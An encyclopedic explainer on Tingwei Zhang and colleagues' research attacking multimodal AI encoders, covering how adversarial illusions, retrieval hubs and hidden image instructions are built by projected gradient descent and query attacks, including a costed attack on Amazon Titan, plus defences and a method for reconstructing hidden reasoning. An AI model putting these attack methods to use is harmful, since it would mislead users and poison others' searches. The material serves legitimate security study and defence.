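# Tingwei Zhang's research on adversarial illusions, adversarial hubs and hidden meta-instructions in multimodal models

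## Who Tingwei Zhang is and how multimodal models compare images, sound and text

Tingwei Zhang is a computer security researcher who studies how attackers can mislead AI systems with altered images and sounds. He has done most of this work as a PhD student at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, where Vitaly Shmatikov advises him.

Three of Zhang's papers study multimodal models, which handle more than one modality, or kind of input, such as text, images, thermal images and sound. All three start from the observation that someone can change a photograph or a recording so slightly that a person still takes it for what it was, while a model treats it as something else. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) used this to make an image or a sound match a target they chose. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*,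 Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) made one item come up in thousands of unrelated searches. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hid instructions in pictures by altering them, which slanted what a model told users about those pictures.

### Career and collaborators

Zhang was a third-year PhD student when he presented the three papers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in autumn 2025. According to his biography in *UMass AI&Sec Fall '25 Seminar* (2025), he studies security and privacy problems in machine learning, particularly in real-world and adversarial conditions, and his goal is "secure, ethical, and privacy-preserving AI systems".

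Several researchers publish under the name Tingwei Zhang. The one discussed here earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Virginia in 2023, after working on black-box attacks (attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see) in David Evans's security research group. The group's roster, *Graduated PhD Students*, lists his next step as a PhD at Cornell with Shmatikov. He is therefore almost certainly the Tingwei Zhang who wrote *SoK* (2023), a survey of such attacks, with Evans and four others, including lead authors Suya and Suri. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's label for papers that organize existing research. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, accepted the survey for 2024, according to a conference poster by Suya and colleagues.

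Fnu Suya, who finished a PhD in Evans's group in 2023 and moved to the University of Tennessee, later worked with Tingwei Zhang on hubs. Rishi Jha of Cornell Tech co-wrote the papers on illusions and hubs. Eugene Bagdasarian of UMass Amherst (spelled Bagdasaryan in earlier papers) co-wrote the papers on illusions and hidden instructions. Collin Zhang, another of Shmatikov's students, worked on hubs and hidden instructions, and John X. Morris worked on hidden instructions. Tingwei Zhang has set out his positions almost entirely in joint papers like these, which do not separate his views from his co-authors'.

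The illusions paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference on computer security. In UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian Wins Distinguished Paper Award at 2024 USENIX Security Symposium*, Bagdasarian credits Shmatikov with the idea to link the research to René Magritte, the Belgian surrealist who painted images that contradict their captions. The paper's altered images include a Magritte painting of an apple. RSAC (2025), a large security industry conference, hosted a session on the same work. The paper on hidden instructions appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, according to Bagdasarian's publication list.

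By 2026 Tingwei Zhang was also publishing on attacks that involve only text. Collin Zhang lists a paper with him and Shmatikov, *Adversarial Decoding*, in the Findings of EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. The paper is about generating readable documents that serve an attacker's purpose. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), appeared in March 2026. AI companies often hide a model's step-by-step working and show users only the answer and a short summary. The researchers trained a model to write plausible working from the answer and summary. They then collected answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and fine-tuned a small open model on the reconstructed working. The small model scored 52.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 16.4% after fine-tuning on the answers and summaries alone.

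### One space for pictures, sounds and sentences

A computer cannot directly compare a photograph of a dog with the word "dog", because one is a grid of colour values and the other is a string of letters. To make them comparable, multimodal systems use encoders, the parts of a model that turn each input into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe did this for single words. Newer encoders do it for several modalities and place all the embeddings in one shared space. CLIP covers images and text, AudioCLIP adds sound, and ImageBind handles six modalities.

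The shared space comes from contrastive training. Developers collect pairs that belong together, such as a picture of wolves and the caption "Wolves". Each modality has its own encoder, and training adjusts the encoders so that the vectors of a true pair move closer together and the vectors of unrelated inputs move apart. After training on many pairs, the vectors for wolf pictures are close to those for wolf captions and farther from those for sheep. Nobody has to specify which numbers in a vector stand for "wolf", because a vector's meaning to the system depends entirely on which other vectors are near it.

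Training on some pairs can also bring together modalities that the developers never paired. If a model is trained to place both pictures and sounds near their captions, a picture of a dog and a recording of barking may end up near each other too. Zhang and colleagues call this emergent alignment. "Alignment" here means closeness in the shared space. In their conference slides, they warn listeners not to confuse it with safety alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

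The usual yardstick for closeness is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It runs from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to -1 (opposite directions). To compute it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For example, a search query might have the vector (1, 0) and the collection might hold two items, (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. The query's similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 with the first item and 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 with the second. The search returns the first item because its similarity is higher.

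Now suppose the owner of the losing item alters its picture so that its vector becomes (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to the query rises to 0.8, and the search ranks it first. A person looking at the two pictures would see no reason for the new ranking. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, but they have hundreds of entries or more, which gives an attacker far more directions in which to move the vector.

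### What systems do with the vectors

Training a good encoder is expensive, so many developers build on a pretrained one. The resulting pipeline has two stages. The encoder turns the input into a vector, and a second component, the downstream task, uses only that vector and not the original image or sound.

Zero-shot classification is the simplest case. The system stores one vector per class, such as the average of several known examples, and labels a new input with the class whose vector is nearest. Because every modality shares the space, it can label a recording with a class that its developers defined using pictures. Retrieval works in nearly the same way. The system computes the cosine similarity between the query and each item in a gallery, then returns the few most similar items.

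Generators use the vectors to produce images or text. Some diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, use a CLIP embedding as the description of what to draw. ImageBind's image encoder started as a copy of CLIP's, so these models also accept ImageBind vectors, including those computed from sounds. PandaGPT, an instruction-following language model, writes text from ImageBind vectors.

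A visual language model (VLM) takes an image and a question and answers in text. Its image encoder turns the image into vectors, the system joins these to the vectors for the user's words, and a language model writes the answer from the combined sequence. This process does not rank anything by cosine similarity. But because the image reaches the language model in the same form as the user's question, someone may be able to make an image act as an instruction.

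In all of these systems, an error by the encoder passes to every later component, and the component that makes the final decision cannot check the encoder's output against the original input.

### Perturbations, and how an attacker finds them

A perturbation is a limited change to the pixels of an image or the sample values of a recording. Research on perturbations that fool deep neural networks goes back to 2014, and most of it has concerned image classifiers. Suya and colleagues give the standard definitions of two kinds of attack, where x is the original input, δ is the perturbation and f is the classifier. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x + δ) is any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is usually harder. The attacks in Zhang's work on illusions are also targeted, but at a location in the embedding space rather than a label, so the attacker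 does not need to know what the downstream task will be.

Researchers limit the size of the perturbation with a bound, epsilon (ε). Zhang and his co-authors mostly use a bound that caps the change to each individual value. Digital images normally store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 for each of red, green and blue, so an epsilon of 16/255 lets each colour value move by at most 16 steps. A red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 104 to 136. In their work on hubs, Zhang and his colleagues set this limit for images and 0.05 for audio. They say the bound is there so that the altered item keeps its meaning for people (a spammer wants the advertisement to stay legible) and doesn't look suspicious to anyone who inspects it. The bound only approximates these aims, because whether a viewer notices a change of 16 steps depends on the picture and on where the changes fall.

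The standard method for finding the most effective combination of changes within the bound is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the same kind of calculation as training, but adjusts the input instead of the model. The attacker measures how far the current image is from the goal, for example how dissimilar its embedding is from the target's, and computes a gradient that shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would help. The attacker then changes all the values slightly in the helpful direction and resets any value outside the bound to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection" in the name. Zhang and colleagues repeated this cycle 1,000 times for each hub.

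Such small changes can move an embedding far because PGD coordinates them across all of the image's values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of these. The changes all push the embedding in one direction, so their effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

### What the attacker knows about the model

PGD needs gradients, which require access to the model's internals. An attack with such access is called white-box. Attackers can often get this access because many products rely on encoders that anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Bagdasarian told UMass Amherst that reliance on outside embeddings has exposed even private pipelines to attack.

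Black-box attacks work without access to the target model's internals, and there are two main kinds. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can inspect, and hopes the result also works on the target. Using several surrogates tends to help, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one model. In a query-based attack, the attacker repeatedly submits inputs to the target and learns from its responses. Zhang's papers adapt Square Attack, an existing method that makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. It does not need gradients, but it needs many queries, and the hub experiments allowed up to 100,000. Hybrid attacks start with an input made on surrogates and refine it by querying the target.

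Suya and colleagues' main complaint was that these categories hide a good deal of variation. They collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the model interactively, how much the model's interface reveals, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. They found that some papers had compared a new attack with an older one that had less information. When they gave one such older attack the same surrogate models as the newer one, the claimed improvement disappeared. They also found a gap in the research on interfaces that report confidence scores for only the top few labels. The best attack they could build for that setting did worse than existing attacks that use only a single label and no scores, although the extra information should have made the task easier.

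Later work gives further reason for caution about black-box success rates. *TransferBench* (2025) found that earlier tests of attacks built on several surrogates were overly optimistic because they ignored how the choice of surrogates affects the results and how well the attacks work against models hardened to resist them. *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (2025) tested attacks on commercial cloud services. Papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks worked less well on the real services, and the study traced the difference to common mistakes in evaluation. Neither study tested Zhang's attacks. But a success rate from a white-box experiment is weak evidence of what an outsider could do to a closed product, and even a black-box rate depends on what the experimenters allowed the attacker to know.

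### Attacking a model and attacking its user

Much of the research on manipulated images in chatbots concerns jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to break its own safety rules. This user does not mind if the forbidden text the model produces has nothing to do with the uploaded picture.

In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party plants instructions in content such as a web page, an email or an image, and an unsuspecting user gives that content to a model. The model may then follow instructions that the user never wrote and cannot see. The concept is older than Zhang's work, and the early examples mostly involved text. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only one image. This attacker cannot add words to the conversation, does not know what the user will ask, and may not know which model the user will choose.

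The attack therefore succeeds only if the answer responds to the question, fits the picture and still has the slant the attacker wants. A victim who asks about a stock chart and receives a string of abuse will realise that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier image attacks mostly fail to meet these conditions because they push the model towards fixed text whatever the user asks.

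Illusions and hubs contain no instructions, so they are not strictly prompt injection, but they similarly harm people through content that someone else supplied. For example, an attacker can upload a doctored picture to a shop's catalogue or a social network and disrupt other people's searches and recommendations. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a core principle of security that any third-party content may be hostile, and almost all the content handled by a search engine or an assistant that reads the open web comes from third parties.

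## How adversarial illusions make an image or sound match a chosen target

The research on adversarial illusions first appeared in August 2023 as a preprint titled "Ceci n'est pas une pomme" ("This is not an apple"), after a Magritte painting. Zhang was not yet an author. He is the first author of the version published a year later at USENIX Security, and Rishi Jha is the second. An appendix credits the two with comparable contributions.

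An adversarial illusion is an image or sound that seems unchanged to a person but whose embedding is close to that of a target the attacker chose, usually a piece of text. In one demonstration, the researchers altered a picture of the Magritte apple so that ImageBind placed it near a sentence by the painter, "Everything we see hides another thing." Programs that generate images and text from ImageBind's vectors then processed the altered picture as if it were that sentence.

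### Aiming at a point in the embedding space

Suppose x is the original image, t is the target text and δ is the perturbation. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

1 − cos(E_image(x + δ), E_text(t)), with no single value changing by more than ε

where E_image and E_text are the encoders for the two modalities. The expression is 1 when the two vectors are at right angles and falls to 0 when they point the same way. Zhang and colleagues chose cosine similarity because it ignores the vectors' lengths, which can differ between modalities that the encoder's developers never paired in training, such as audio and text in ImageBind.

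An attacker with access to the encoder's internals can use projected gradient descent to make an image or sound match the chosen target. The researchers ran it for 7,500 steps per input, but they note that fewer than 50 are enough to fool most of the models.

This is a standard technique, and in their conference talk the researchers asked whether illusions are just ordinary adversarial examples. Part of their answer was that an illusion targets a location in the shared space instead of one classifier's label, so the attacker doesn't need to know which program will use the vector.

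If a photograph has nearly the same vector as the words "a man in a prison cell", an image generator will tend to draw a prisoner and a captioning program will tend to describe one. An attacker could make the illusion today and use it against an application built on the same encoder next year.

The attacker can choose a target of a kind that the application does not accept as input. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility tool that takes pictures and describes them aloud. It has no text input, but an attacker can still choose any sentence as the target and give the tool a picture aligned with it. The attacker needs to alter only one input and does not have to tamper with the encoder or its training data, so any picture or recording that such a system takes from outside could carry the attack.

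### How close the illusions get

For most of the experiments, the researchers drew 100 items at random from a standard dataset and paired each with a random target, so they could not pick easy cases, such as turning one breed of dog into another. But with 100 items, a difference of a few percentage points between two results means little.

In ImageBind, a photograph and its correct label had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees between their embeddings. This does little harm in normal use, because a classifier only needs the right label to be nearer than the others. But it leaves a lot of room for an attacker to bring an input closer to a label than any genuine photograph is.

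Before the attack, the average similarity between a photograph and its random target was 0.09, an angle of about 85 degrees. Changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of the full range, for example from 120 to 121, raised the similarity to 0.57, and ImageBind assigned the attacker's label to 93% of the altered images. At a limit of 16/255, the similarity was 0.96, an angle of about 17 degrees, and the attack succeeded every time. By comparison, ImageBind labelled only 67% of unaltered images correctly. AudioCLIP assigned the attacker's label 90% of the time at 1/255 and 100% of the time at 16/255.

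The other modalities needed larger changes, as these results for ImageBind show:

| Test | Correct on unaltered inputs | Attack success, smallest change tried | Attack success, larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 67% | 93% (1/255) | 100% (16/255) |
| Classifying thermal images | 68% | 39% (1/255) | 100% (8/255) |
| Classifying sounds | 23% | 13% (0.005) | 100% (0.05) |
| Retrieving captions for sounds | 13% | 1% (0.005) | 99% (0.05) |

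ImageBind's developers never trained it on pairs of sounds and texts, so any match between the two is emergent, but the attack exploited it just as well. In one example, a recording of a barking dog moved step by step towards the text "A classical concert", and the output of downstream programs gradually changed until they identified it as a concert. AudioCLIP was more fragile than ImageBind, with 93% success at an epsilon of 0.005. But the same epsilon isn't equivalent for the two models, because it limits changes to a spectrogram (a picture of how loud each frequency is over time) for ImageBind and changes to the sound wave itself for AudioCLIP.

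The thermal test was easier than it looks because it had only two labels, "Person" and "Street". The attacker's label was the wrong one of the two, and ImageBind already chose it for 32% of unaltered images. The altered thermal images stayed farther from their targets than colour images did, at 0.42 for a bound of 16/255. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because thermal images started farther away and have one channel rather than three, which leaves the attacker fewer values to change.

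### Pictures and sentences generated from illusions

Classification is a lenient test because the target only has to score higher than the other labels. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work on visual chatbots for a related shortcut, measuring only how close an altered image came to its target. They argue that an attack on a generator succeeds only if the generated output shows what the attacker wanted.

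They therefore passed illusions made at 16/255 through BindDiffusion, which generates images from ImageBind vectors, and labelled the generated images with a separate image classifier. The attacker's target was the classifier's top label for 64% of these images and among its top five for 92%. For images generated from unaltered photographs, the classifier identified the original subject only 42% of the time. The researchers expect the attack to improve as the generators do.

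When run on the altered photographs themselves, the same classifier gave 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% before the alteration, and never gave the attacker's target label. So the altered photographs still resembled their originals to another model, and the false meaning appeared only after ImageBind encoded them.

To test text generation, the researchers altered street scenes from the thermal dataset to align with the words "A criminal with a gun". They asked PandaGPT what was in each image, then asked GPT-4o whether the reply described anything unsafe. None of the replies about unaltered images did. For illusions, the share of unsafe replies was probably 68%, the figure in both the paper's results table and the conference slides, though the paper's text gives 64%. The experiment is weaker evidence than the classification results because a reply could count as unsafe without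 mentioning a criminal or a gun. The researchers also used ImageBind's encoder for ordinary images instead of its thermal one, because PandaGPT handles thermal vectors badly.

### Attacks without access to the model

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can inspect the encoder. Zhang and colleagues also made illusions on one encoder and tried them on others, and success depended almost entirely on whether the encoders shared the same underlying CLIP design. ImageBind builds on a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer (ViT), while AudioCLIP builds on one that uses an older design, ResNet-50. OpenCLIP, an open family of CLIP models, includes both designs. Illusions made on either ImageBind or OpenCLIP's ViT model worked on the other 100% of the time. Between AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP's ResNet model, the success rates were 88% and 92%, depending on the direction. Between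 encoders with different designs, the rates were 0% or 1%.

Using both OpenCLIP models as surrogates closed this gap. The same illusions fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time. The researchers report an overall rate of 97.5% in their slides, but that average includes the two OpenCLIP models used to make the illusions.

A bigger caveat is that the illusions fooled only a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, which its developers had released for compatibility with CLIP. They did not transfer to the finished model. The experiment therefore shows that one image can fool two encoders of different designs. It is not good evidence that illusions work on unrelated encoders, because both encoders were close to the CLIP models used to attack them.

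Query-based attacks avoid this problem because the attacker works on the target model directly. Without using the model's internals, the researchers fooled classification with ImageBind in 98% of cases, after about 19,000 queries on average, and classification with AudioCLIP in all cases, after about 4,000. But their scoring rule rewarded closeness to the target and penalised closeness to the other labels. It works best if the attacker knows those labels, so this attack depends more on the downstream task than the white-box attack does.

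The query experiments also show that an attacker can fool an unknown task, but may need to get much closer to the target for some tasks than for others. The search stopped as soon as an illusion fooled the classifier, at an average similarity of 0.26 for ImageBind. Almost none of these illusions fooled the image generator. When the researchers let the search use all 100,000 queries, similarity rose to 0.37 and the generator drew something recognisable as the target 38% of the time.

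### The test on Amazon Titan

Zhang and colleagues attacked Titan, an embedding model that Amazon sells access to by the query, without knowing anything about its internals. On a sample of 50 images, the query-based attack made a classifier built on Titan choose the target label 30% of the time. The hybrid attack starts from illusions made on the OpenCLIP models. Only 3% of these fooled Titan without further queries, but the full hybrid attack succeeded 42% of the time.

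The experiment showed that a closed commercial product was vulnerable, which most of the other results could not show. It is weaker evidence that the hybrid method is better, because success rates of 42% and 30% on 50 images differ by only six successes, which could easily be chance. The illusions also reached an average similarity of only 0.42, below the 0.47 of Titan's true pairs. If Titan behaves like ImageBind, where generation needed higher similarity than classification did, these images would probably not have fooled a generator.

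Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the hybrid attack at $108 per 100 images, at Amazon's price of $0.00006 per query. This probably covers only successful attempts. The reported average was 18,019 queries, but 58% of attempts failed, and if each of those had used the full 100,000 queries, the average across all attempts would have been above 50,000. Even so, an attempt that used all 100,000 queries would have cost $6.

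### Compression and consistency checks

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and a perturbation consists largely of such detail. When the researchers compressed each illusion before encoding it, success fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. They then made new illusions that took the compression into account, which succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP with compression, and 72% and 98% without it.

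After compression, though, the adapted illusions' similarity to the target in ImageBind was only about 0.40, compared with 0.77 for unadapted illusions without compression. A similarity of 0.40 is plenty for classification, the only task on which the researchers tested the adapted illusions. But query-based illusions with a similarity of 0.37 had fooled the image generator less than half the time, so compression may still give generators some protection.

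Another defence checks whether an image's embedding stays nearly the same when the image is slightly blurred, flipped or recoloured, as it should for a normal photograph. Across six such changes, the average similarity to the original embedding in ImageBind was 0.88 for normal images but only 0.37 for illusions, which makes the illusions easy to spot. JPEG-resistant illusions scored 0.78, close enough to normal images for the two ranges to overlap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their adapted attack defeats this check too, but they compared averages and did not report how many illusions a working detector would catch or how many normal images it would reject. On AudioCLIP the gap was wider, at 0.89 for normal images and 0.68 for JPEG-resistant illusions, so a detector might still catch a good share of them.

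### Why no single bound is right

A more ambitious defence is to build an encoder that guarantees close embeddings for any two inputs that differ by less than some distance. For classifiers, researchers call this kind of guarantee certified robustness. Zhang and colleagues argue that no choice of distance would work for embeddings, extending an argument that Tramèr and colleagues made about image classifiers in 2020.

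Their counterexample uses colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. One change larger than 0.3 leaves a picture looking much the same, so a good encoder should keep the two versions together and the guarantee must extend beyond 0.3. Another change, smaller than 0.3, makes the picture visibly different, so a good encoder should separate the two versions and the guarantee must stop short of 0.3. No distance satisfies both conditions, because the largest change to any one pixel is a poor measure of whether a picture's meaning has changed. The authors know of no measure that works for every downstream task.

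The argument rules out a complete guarantee but not a partial one. An encoder with a guarantee up to 16/255, or about 0.06 on this scale, would stop the image attacks that succeeded at that size and force attackers to make larger changes, which people may be more likely to notice. Zhang and colleagues doubted that anyone could build such an encoder without harming its normal matching. They expected adversarial training, in which developers include perturbed inputs in the training data, to significantly reduce accuracy on downstream tasks.

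Later work suggests that forecast was too pessimistic. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) extended tests and training defences to encoders that cover six modalities. *RLBind* (2025) applied a two-stage training defence to LanguageBind, an encoder that ties every other modality to text. The retrained model was more accurate than the original on normal inputs and more robust to bounded perturbations for images, audio, thermal images and video.

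### Rebuilding the image before encoding it

The defence aimed most directly at illusions cleans the input image without changing the encoder. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) passed each image through a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the VAE has learned what ordinary images look like, the rebuilt version tends to keep the subject and lose the perturbation. Rebuilding is partly random, so they made ten versions of each image, ran the downstream task on each, and took a majority vote.

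They tested the defence on the illusions that Zhang's group had released for ImageBind, using BindDiffusion to generate images from them. Without the defence, the generated images matched the attacker's target 62% of the time and never matched the original subject. With it, they never matched the target and matched the original subject 43% of the time, about the same as the 42% for unaltered images with no defence.

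JPEG compression also reduced matches with the target to 0%, but it recovered the right answer only 25% of the time, and the best simple transformation did so 32% of the time. The new method did better than both, mostly because of the vote, since a single pass through the VAE recovered only 22%. According to the supplement to *Breaking the Illusion*, the VAE adds only 2.3% to the computation for one image, but voting requires all ten versions to go through the encoder and the generator.

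What happened to JPEG compression makes it important to test whether an attacker who knows about the VAE can get round it. Akbarian and colleagues gave the attacker access to the VAE and 3,000 steps per image. Every attempt failed, and most ended with a similarity to the target below 0.19, whereas attacks without the VAE usually passed 0.8 within 1,000 steps. This is encouraging, but the researchers attribute the failure partly to the VAE disrupting the gradients that guide the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences which work this way often fail against attackers who find another way to obtain a useful gradient. The test did not include an attack designed to do this or one that needs no gradients, and it covered only images and only ImageBind.

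### Newer models

ImageBind and AudioCLIP are old models by the standards of late 2026, and later studies only partly test whether newer models have the same weakness. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested eight recent embedding models, including proprietary ones, and found that all kinds could be manipulated, but its attack added short strings of text rather than altering images or sounds. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), researchers altered images so that open-source visual question-answering models described a military tank as an ambulance. Neither study repeated the Titan experiment by testing imperceptibly altered images on a current commercial embedding model.

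Illusions are designed to match a chosen target, which also limits them. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) found that conventional targeted examples generalise poorly beyond the exact target, so an image aimed at one search query may not come up for a different one.

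## How adversarial hubs make one item appear in thousands of searches

An illusion aimed at one search query is of little use to a spammer, who wants an advertisement to appear whatever people search for. A single picture would have to be closer to thousands of unrelated queries than the pictures those queries describe are. Zhang and colleagues made pictures and recordings that do this, and first posted the work in December 2024 and revised it in May 2026. They exploited a property of high-dimensional spaces that search engineers already knew caused problems.

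### Hubs that arise by accident

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few items are usually close to a great many others for reasons unrelated to their meaning. These items are called hubs, and the phenomenon is called hubness. Zhang and colleagues measured it on 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions from MS COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. In 25,000 searches, one per caption, each photograph ranks first five times on average. With ImageBind's vectors, the strongest natural hub ranked first 102 times.

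Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, explain why the middle of a collection attracts queries. Suppose the points form a cloud with total variance m. The squared distance from a point to the centre averages m, but the squared distance between two points averages 2m, because both points vary around the centre. In two or three dimensions, distances vary so much that most points have a neighbour nearer than the centre. In hundreds of dimensions, the variation largely averages out, so nearly every pair of points is about √(2m) apart. The centre is only about √m from a typical point, which makes it nearer than any other point. This no longer holds if the collection is large enough to fill the space densely, or if most of the variation lies in a few directions.

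An item that happens to lie nearer the centre than the rest therefore tends to become a hub. But Li and colleagues found almost nothing at the centre of real collections, so an item that an attacker manages to put there should appear in many more searches than any natural hub.

### Moving an item to the centre

The attacker first collects n sample queries and encodes them. Some vectors may be longer than others, so the attacker scales each to length 1 before taking the average:

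c = (1/n) Σ E(qᵢ) / ‖E(qᵢ)‖

The attacker then runs the same attack used for illusions, but with c as the target instead of the vector of a single text. They can start from any picture or recording.

The average is the right target because no other point has a higher average similarity with the sample. This similarity equals the length of c, which depends on how closely the queries cluster. A hundred queries at right angles to one another would have an average only 0.1 long, and a hub there would attract hardly any of them. Captions cluster much more closely. In ImageBind, two random captions have an average similarity of 0.219, and the centre of all the captions has an average similarity of 0.454 with them.

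A photograph and its own caption have an average similarity of only 0.311. Zhang and colleagues could not move an image all the way to the centre while changing each colour value by at most 16/255, but its average similarity to the captions reached 0.392. On average, the altered image was therefore closer to a caption than the caption's own photograph was. Some true pairs score well above 0.311, so the hub outranks many correct answers but not all.

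The researchers also tried aiming the hub at the medoid, the real query closest to all the others in the sample, instead of at the sample's average. The share of searches in which the hub ranked first fell from 85.1% to 11.8%.

### The gap between modalities

True pairs score so low because ImageBind places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. A random image and a random text have an average similarity of 0.014, while two random images average 0.292.

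The gap leaves text-to-image search exposed. All the genuine photographs are a long way from the query, and an image that moves towards the text region has little competition there. If the query is itself a picture, the gallery items are already in its region, and the hub has to beat pictures that really do resemble the query. Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, but it fits their results for ImageBind:

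| Search | Hub comes first (R@1) | Hub in first ten (R@10) | Right answer first, without and with the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions to photographs (MS COCO) | 85.1% | 99.0% | 48.4% → 10.9% |
| Captions to sounds (AudioCaps) | 52.2% | 81.3% | 10.6% → 7.3% |
| Bird photographs to bird photographs (CUB-200-2011) | 5.5% | 87.7% | 59.2% → 55.7% |

For the first row, the researchers made 100 hubs, each from 100 random captions, and tested them one at a time. A typical hub ranked first for about 21,000 of the 25,000 captions, roughly 200 times as many as the strongest natural hub. Using more captions to make each hub barely improved the result. With the permitted change halved to 8/255, the hub still ranked first for 62.8% of captions. Quadrupling the original limit to 64/255 raised its share to only 91.5%.

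Results for other encoders ranged from 62.0% on AudioCLIP to 97.6% on OpenCLIP's ResNet model. AudioCLIP's apparent resistance is little reason to use it, because it ranked the right photograph first for only 18.8% of captions before the attack.

A hub takes the top place without changing the order of the other results. In the MS COCO test, adding the hub to the gallery lowered the share of captions with the right photograph in the first ten results from 81.0% to 79.8%. Someone looking through the results would see one piece of spam and still find the picture. The attack does more damage to a system that acts on only the first result.

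In image-to-image search, an adversarial hub's advantage over natural hubs can be small. With OpenCLIP's ViT model on the bird photographs, the adversarial hub ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. But the adversarial hub was in the top ten for 90.7% of queries, which may be enough for an advertiser.

### Hubs for one subject

A universal hub is easy to notice because the same picture turns up in every search. So Zhang and colleagues also built concept-specific hubs, which use the same method but average only the queries about a chosen subject. For word-based hubs, they picked 100 words for visible things and, for each word, averaged all the captions containing it. For cluster-based hubs, they sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups by how close their vectors were. A cluster can include captions about mountain climbing and camping that share no words.

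Word-based hubs ranked first for 28.6% of the captions they targeted and in the top ten for 61.7%, but reached the top ten for only 0.7% of other captions. Cluster-based hubs ranked first for every targeted caption, probably because captions with the same general meaning have vectors that are closer together than those of captions that only share a word.

However, cluster-based hubs also ranked first for 8.6% of unrelated captions. The researchers call this a modest trade-off, but it means that a hub aimed at about 25 captions also came first for some 2,000 others. The 100% figure also overstates the attack's success, because the researchers tested each hub on the same captions they used to build it.

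### Query-bank normalisation

The main defence they tested, query-bank normalisation, was designed for natural hubs. The search system keeps a bank of typical queries and notes which gallery items come top for any of them. When one of these items also comes top for a user's query, the system adjusts its score:

adjusted score = exp(β·s) / Σₖ exp(β·pₖ)

Here, s is the item's similarity to the user's query, the pₖ are its similarities to the bank queries that match it best, and β sets the strength of the correction. An item that matches many bank queries closely has a large denominator, so its score drops.

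This works very well against universal hubs. Their R@1 on MS COCO fell from 85.1% to 0%, and the right photograph came first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more often than in an undefended gallery with no hub. The defence did little against concept-specific hubs. Word-based hubs still came first for 22.9% of their targets and cluster-based hubs for 95.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the targeted queries differ too much from the typical ones in the bank. The defence may help an attacker stay hidden, because it cut the share of unrelated captions for which cluster-based hubs came first from 8.6% to 0.1%.

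The defence also requires a lot of computation. A large service might need millions or billions of queries in its bank, and it has to redo the calculations whenever someone adds an item. If it updates only periodically, a new hub goes unchecked until the next update. A variant that uses only part of the bank runs over 100 times faster but is less effective. With this variant, universal hubs still came first for 3.3% of captions and reached the top ten for 45.2%, compared with 12.2% under the full defence.

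Altering images before encoding them, for example with JPEG compression or blurring, reduced R@1 for the right photographs by an average of 14.1% across the encoders. Hubs that the researchers made with these changes in mind achieved an R@1 of 24.6%, well below 85.1% but far above that of any natural hub.

### What the attacker has to know

All the results so far assume that the attacker has the encoder. Zhang and colleagues say they assume this partly to measure how robust retrieval systems are under a strong attack, following earlier research on adversarial examples. They also argue that the assumption is realistic because most deployed systems use one of a few image and audio encoders, so an attacker can often guess the design and include a similar model among the surrogates.

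Their transfer experiments show how much depends on that guess. They made hubs on three of their four encoders and tested them on the fourth. The hubs came first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind and 76.2% on OpenCLIP's ViT model, two models with nearly the same image encoder. The figures were only 0.2% on AudioCLIP and 0.1% on OpenCLIP's ResNet model. Those two are also similar in design, so including a model similar to the target among the surrogates does not guarantee success.

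An attacker who can only submit inputs to the encoder and read the resulting vectors can still make hubs, but much weaker ones. After up to 100,000 queries, these hubs came first for 0.7% to 5.0% of captions, depending on the encoder, far below 85.1%. On ImageBind, though, even 0.7% means coming first for about 175 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

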